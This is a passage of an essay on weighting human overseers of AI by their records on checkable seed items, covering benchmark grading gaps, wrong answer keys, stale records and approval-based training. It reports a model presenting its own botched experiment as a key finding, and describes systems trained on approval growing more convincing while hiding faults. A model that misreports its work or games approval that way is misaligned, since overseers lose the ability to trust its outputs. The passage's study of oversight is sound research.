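All the experiments with human judges used questions that somebody could already answer. If the targets can be checked but checking them all would take too much time or money, an organiser can check a random sample and use those items as seeds, which will then be just like the targets. Targets that can't be checked need seeds of a different kind, and recent work with AI systems gives some idea of how different they may be.

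### What automatic tests leave out

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give this as one reason AI systems are less useful at work than their scores suggest. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 65%.

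The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To catch this mistake, an overseer would have to ask whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal it. Reviewers of safety arguments often have to ask the same question.

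In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the next versions were almost level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Benchmarks were less misleading for the earlier versions, which tied on the work tasks and were only two points apart on the index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November test was about as small, large differences on three tasks could account for the whole gap.

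SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from 12 Python projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's patch works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't fix the bug. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the automated tests. These scores measure models, not the people who judge them, but if benchmark performance and good work can differ this much, an overseer may be good at judging one and not the other.

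The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The gap still matters to an overseer who has to accept or reject a patch as it stands.

Suppose 100 of 200 patches pass their tests, and 50 of those 100 are good enough to accept. One overseer is good at predicting test results and accepts 90% of the patches that pass and 10% of those that fail. Another accepts 90% of the patches that are good enough and 10% of the rest.

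| Overseer is good at | Discrimination if test results are the answer key | Discrimination if the maintainers' standard is the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting test results | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Recognising acceptable patches | 0.40 | 0.80 |

An organiser who used the test results as the answer key would give more weight to the wrong person, and adding more seeds of the same kind would only make this error more certain.

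Checkable tasks also tend to be small. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests simple bug fixes in well-known projects. The human-written fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those for 18 harder tasks in an earlier METR comparison changed more than 500.

A solution with a correct final answer can also contain a bad argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. An organiser who scored reviewers only on whether they accepted right answers would penalise anyone who rejected a solution because of such a step.

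### Mistakes in experts' answer keys

Expert judgments could serve as the answer key instead, but experts make mistakes too. METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Working without some of their usual tools, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. They rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about the last details. An organiser could reduce it by asking experts how good a patch is instead of asking for a yes or no.

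Official answers can be wrong even when a question has one right answer, and disagreement about details can't explain those errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions on many subjects. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that the official answer to 16 was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had several defensible answers. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on whether the solver assumed a maximum of one million or ten million cycles, both standard choices.

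In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole benchmark with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in their wording or explanation, so fewer than 1,143 answers were wrong. Where the question or answer had been wrong, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. Models had probably lost marks for many right answers under the old keys, although the audit may have been better at finding errors that disadvantaged models, since models helped with the checks.

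Ordinary exams seem to have far fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys among 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. Harder subjects probably explain part of the difference, but so does the way people collect hard questions. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of those and 20% of the rest. Keeping only the failures raises the share of wrong keys to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19) = 21%. An organiser who picks the seeds that most people get wrong will raise the share of wrong keys in the same way.

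A few random errors in the answer key are tolerable because they don't change the overseers' ranking, but they make each seed question less informative. If 16% of the answers in the key were wrong, the organiser would need nearly three times as many seed questions to tell an overseer who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

Mistakes that an overseer shares with the key-writer do more damage. Suppose the key is wrong on 16 of 100 seeds, and an overseer makes the same 16 mistakes but gets the other 84 right. That overseer scores 100%, while a better one, who is right on 95% of all the seeds, scores about 81%.

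A low-effort precaution is to recheck the key wherever most people disagree with it. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) used lecture transcripts to work out the answers to 539 classroom poll questions. On 90 of them, most of the class disagreed with the key. A second reading of the transcripts confirmed 62 answers and corrected 28. Rechecking this way doesn't catch mistakes that the key-writer and most of the class share. For the most important seeds, the organiser needs a second specialist to work out the answer without seeing the first specialist's.

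Specialists agree less about where an argument goes wrong than about whether it does. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six people assessed 18 physics solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether there was an error, and 43% on which step contained the first error. If they were equally skilled and erred independently, 86% agreement would mean that each was right about 92% of the time. That is accurate enough for an answer key that records whether a flaw exists. A key that records the exact step is less reliable, although agreement rose to 64% when answers one step apart counted as a match. The 24 solutions with right answers and hidden errors were harder still, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The labels for the seeds that most resemble a persuasive but flawed safety argument may therefore depend on one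 person's opinion.

### Records earned on older systems

An overseer's record shows how well they judged the systems that existed at the time, but newer systems soon replace those. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new high of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

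The kinds of mistakes models make also change. METR's maintainers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests but didn't work properly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only poor code quality. An overseer with a good record of noticing bad style would have been more useful for Opus 4 than for 3.7 Sonnet. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts and are harder to describe. That is one user's impression, but if it's right, a good record of catching invented citations is becoming less valuable.

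An overseer's record may also go out of date faster on some tasks than on others. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* studies games in which AI systems oversee stronger ones. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate but 9% to 14% in three other games. Success fell further as the overseen system got stronger. The overseers were AI systems, so this is only an analogy for people, but it suggests that a record in judging debates might stay useful for longer than one in finding hidden flaws in code.

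Performance weighting requires only that the more accurate overseers stay more accurate than the rest. A new system could make every overseer less accurate without changing their ranking. To test whether the ranking holds, the organiser can have the overseers judge a batch of checked outputs from each new system and compare these scores with their earlier ones. The batches need to be large enough that chance doesn't hide a correlation between the two sets of scores.

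The organiser must also decide how quickly to discount old results. Suppose each overseer judges ten seeds a month, and each result loses half its weight every six months. The record eventually becomes as precise as 173 equally weighted seeds. If results lose half their weight every two months, it is only as precise as 58. For overseers whose true accuracies average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the faster discount lowers the reliability of their scores from 0.70 to 0.44. Constant testing on new systems therefore solves one problem but makes the scores less reliable, unless the organiser can supply many more seeds.

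### Systems trained on approval

Developers often train a system by rewarding outputs that people approve of. Approval rises when the outputs get better, but also when their faults get harder to see. Training discourages hidden faults if somebody later checks the output and the result affects the reward. Without that check, an output with a hidden fault gets the same reward as one with no fault. The system may then become more accurate on checkable questions but only more convincing on the others.

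Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit, and more vulnerable to shared errors, as it relies less on independent evidence. They also point out that people judging work near or beyond expert level may need a model's help to find errors. That help is less useful if the assisting model misses the same errors.

Training that removes mostly obvious errors can change which overseer catches more errors. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Overseer A catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, while B catches 70% and 40%, so A catches 74 errors in total and B catches 64. If training then reduces the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the subtle ones alone, A catches 11 and B catches 15.

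| | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 74% | 37% |
| Overseer B | 64% | 50% |

Overseer A's record was accurate when A earned it, but the errors A was good at catching have mostly disappeared. Performance weighting could make this worse if the weighted verdict is also the training reward, because the more weight A has, the more training rewards the system for errors that A misses. Equal weighting spreads this reward over the errors that different overseers miss, which is a reason to prefer it in training even where performance weighting gives more accurate verdicts.

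An organiser can keep some overseers out of training and use their judgments only for audits. It also helps to check a random sample of approved outputs after each round of training, as thoroughly as the budget allows, and turn the errors found into new seeds. If the system can't tell which outputs will be checked, the sample will be representative of the rest. But a fault that no available check would reveal can't become a seed, however much the organiser spends.

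### Seeds graded by difficulty

If the targets are harder than any available seed, the organiser can at least see what happens to the ranking of overseers as seeds get harder. This takes four steps:

1. Sort the seeds into levels of difficulty, using a measure that doesn't depend on the overseers' own answers, such as how long a specialist took to find the flaw.
2. Recheck the answer keys, especially at the hardest level.
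3. Give every overseer seeds from every level, including both sound and flawed work.
4. Compare the ranking at each level, and base the weights mainly on the hardest level that still separates people.

Two invented overseers show why an average isn't enough:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer C | 98% | 90% | 62% | 83% |
| Overseer D | 88% | 82% | 76% | 82% |

C has a slightly better average, but D is the better choice for hard targets. D's 14-point lead on hard seeds is a little over twice its standard error with 100 hard seeds each, but with only 20 each it is about the same size as its standard error and could easily be luck.

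The FindTheFlaws datasets could provide some of the harder levels. One contains flawed solutions that experts wrote for a difficult science test, and another uses medical questions chosen as likely to mislead models. Recchia and colleagues list only 222 of the 319 medical samples as reliable, and only 120 of the 192 sets of Lojban solutions in one dataset, so an organiser should expect to discard many expensive items.

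If overseers rank the same on easy and hard seed questions, that is some evidence that the ranking will hold for slightly harder targets. It is little evidence about targets so hard that everyone is guessing, where nobody deserves extra weight, or about targets that differ in kind from the seeds. Epoch AI's work tasks, for example, were difficult partly because they were open-ended, and a harder exam question doesn't reproduce that.

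### Judgments scored later

Some targets can become seeds once their answers are known. The organiser records each overseer's verdict, the version of the system and any tools the overseer used, and writes down in advance what will count as the answer. For a software patch, this might be whether the developers have to undo it within a year. For an experiment, it might be whether another team gets the same result. When the answer arrives, the organiser scores the recorded verdicts and updates the weights.

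These seeds are real targets, so the organiser doesn't have to assume that seeds and targets are alike. Zhai and colleagues' 689 uncertain questions could be used this way. Each has a note on why its answer is uncertain and what kind of specialist could settle it, so overseers could give their verdicts before the specialists do.

The main difficulty is that people often find out whether an output was good only if somebody accepted it. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 patches and accepts 60, of which 54 work. Nobody uses the other 40. If 60 of the 100 patches were good, the overseer accepted 90% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones, which is a discrimination of 0.75. If 80 were good, the overseer accepted 67.5% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, and the discrimination is 0.375. The visible record is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the organiser has to test a random sample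 of the rejected patches in a setting where failure does no harm.

Late answers also leave out faults that never become visible. If nobody discovers a security hole in a patch, the overseer who approved it gets credit for a correct verdict. This method gives the most relevant seeds, but they are also the oldest, and the developer may have replaced the system by the time the answers arrive.

### Overturned verdicts

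Errors that experts once accepted are useful as checkable items because they are known to be persuasive. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890, so a reviewer who finds it without help has caught an error that experts missed for eleven years.

An organiser needs obscure examples, because famous ones are no use for overseers who already know them. The questions Zhai and colleagues revised are a possible source. Overseers would see the original question, answer and explanation and say whether they were right. The organiser would mix in questions the audit had confirmed, because an overseer who knew that every verdict had been overturned could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The dataset is public, so overseers would also have to work without looking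 it up.

Using cases where the majority's verdict was later reversed addresses the problem of a majority that always misses the same flaw, as long as someone has since found that kind of flaw. A collection of such cases can't include errors that experts still haven't noticed. The later verdict may be wrong too, so each case needs a reason for the reversal that a specialist can check, such as a counterexample or a failed replication.

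### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof assistant can provide the answer key. This program checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the previous ones. Reviewers can read an ordinary proof and record their verdict before anyone translates it into that language. To make flawed seeds, the organiser can remove a necessary condition from a theorem and have the computer confirm a counterexample to the new version. The seeds can be as hard as any mathematics that people or AI systems can formalise, and the key doesn't depend on an expert's opinion about whether the steps follow.

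A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the written one. A formal proof shows only that the theorem is true, not that every argument for it is sound. For example, a computer has checked a proof of the four-colour theorem, but Kempe's argument for it is still wrong. To score reviewers on the argument, the organiser needs a formal version that follows it step by step. A failed attempt to write that version may mean only that the argument was difficult to translate.

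Skill at finding gaps in proofs may carry over to the deductive parts of a safety argument, such as the derivation of a statistical bound. It is weaker evidence that an overseer can judge whether the bound's assumptions hold for a real AI system. An organiser can test whether the two skills go together by giving overseers checkable arguments with some flaws in the reasoning and others in the assumptions.

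### Separate weights by domain

The errors an overseer must catch depend on both the subject and the system. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a new high of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An overseer may earn a single overall record on work where the system's mistakes are obvious, then have to judge work where they are harder to find.

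Separate weights for each domain avoid this, but they leave fewer seeds for each weight. A compromise is to combine an overseer's score in a domain with their overall score:

estimated accuracy = (n × domain score + k × overall score) / (n + k),

where n is the number of seeds in that domain, and k is how many domain seeds the organiser thinks the overall score is worth. If an overseer gets 6 out of 10 on medical seeds and 80% overall, and k is 20, the estimate for medicine is (6 + 16)/30 = 73%. The organiser should choose a small k if people's skill varies a lot from one domain to another, and a large one if it doesn't.

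Many targets span several domains. A safety argument may depend on statistics, software and experimental design, so the organiser could collect a separate verdict on each part and weight it by the overseers' records in that field. Value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, would not be weighted. Somebody still has to decide whether the parts together support the conclusion, and the seeds for that decision have to be whole arguments. Records based on thirty such seeds, as in the opening example, would have a reliability of about 0.8 if the reviewers' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15, but only about 0.3 if it were 0.05.
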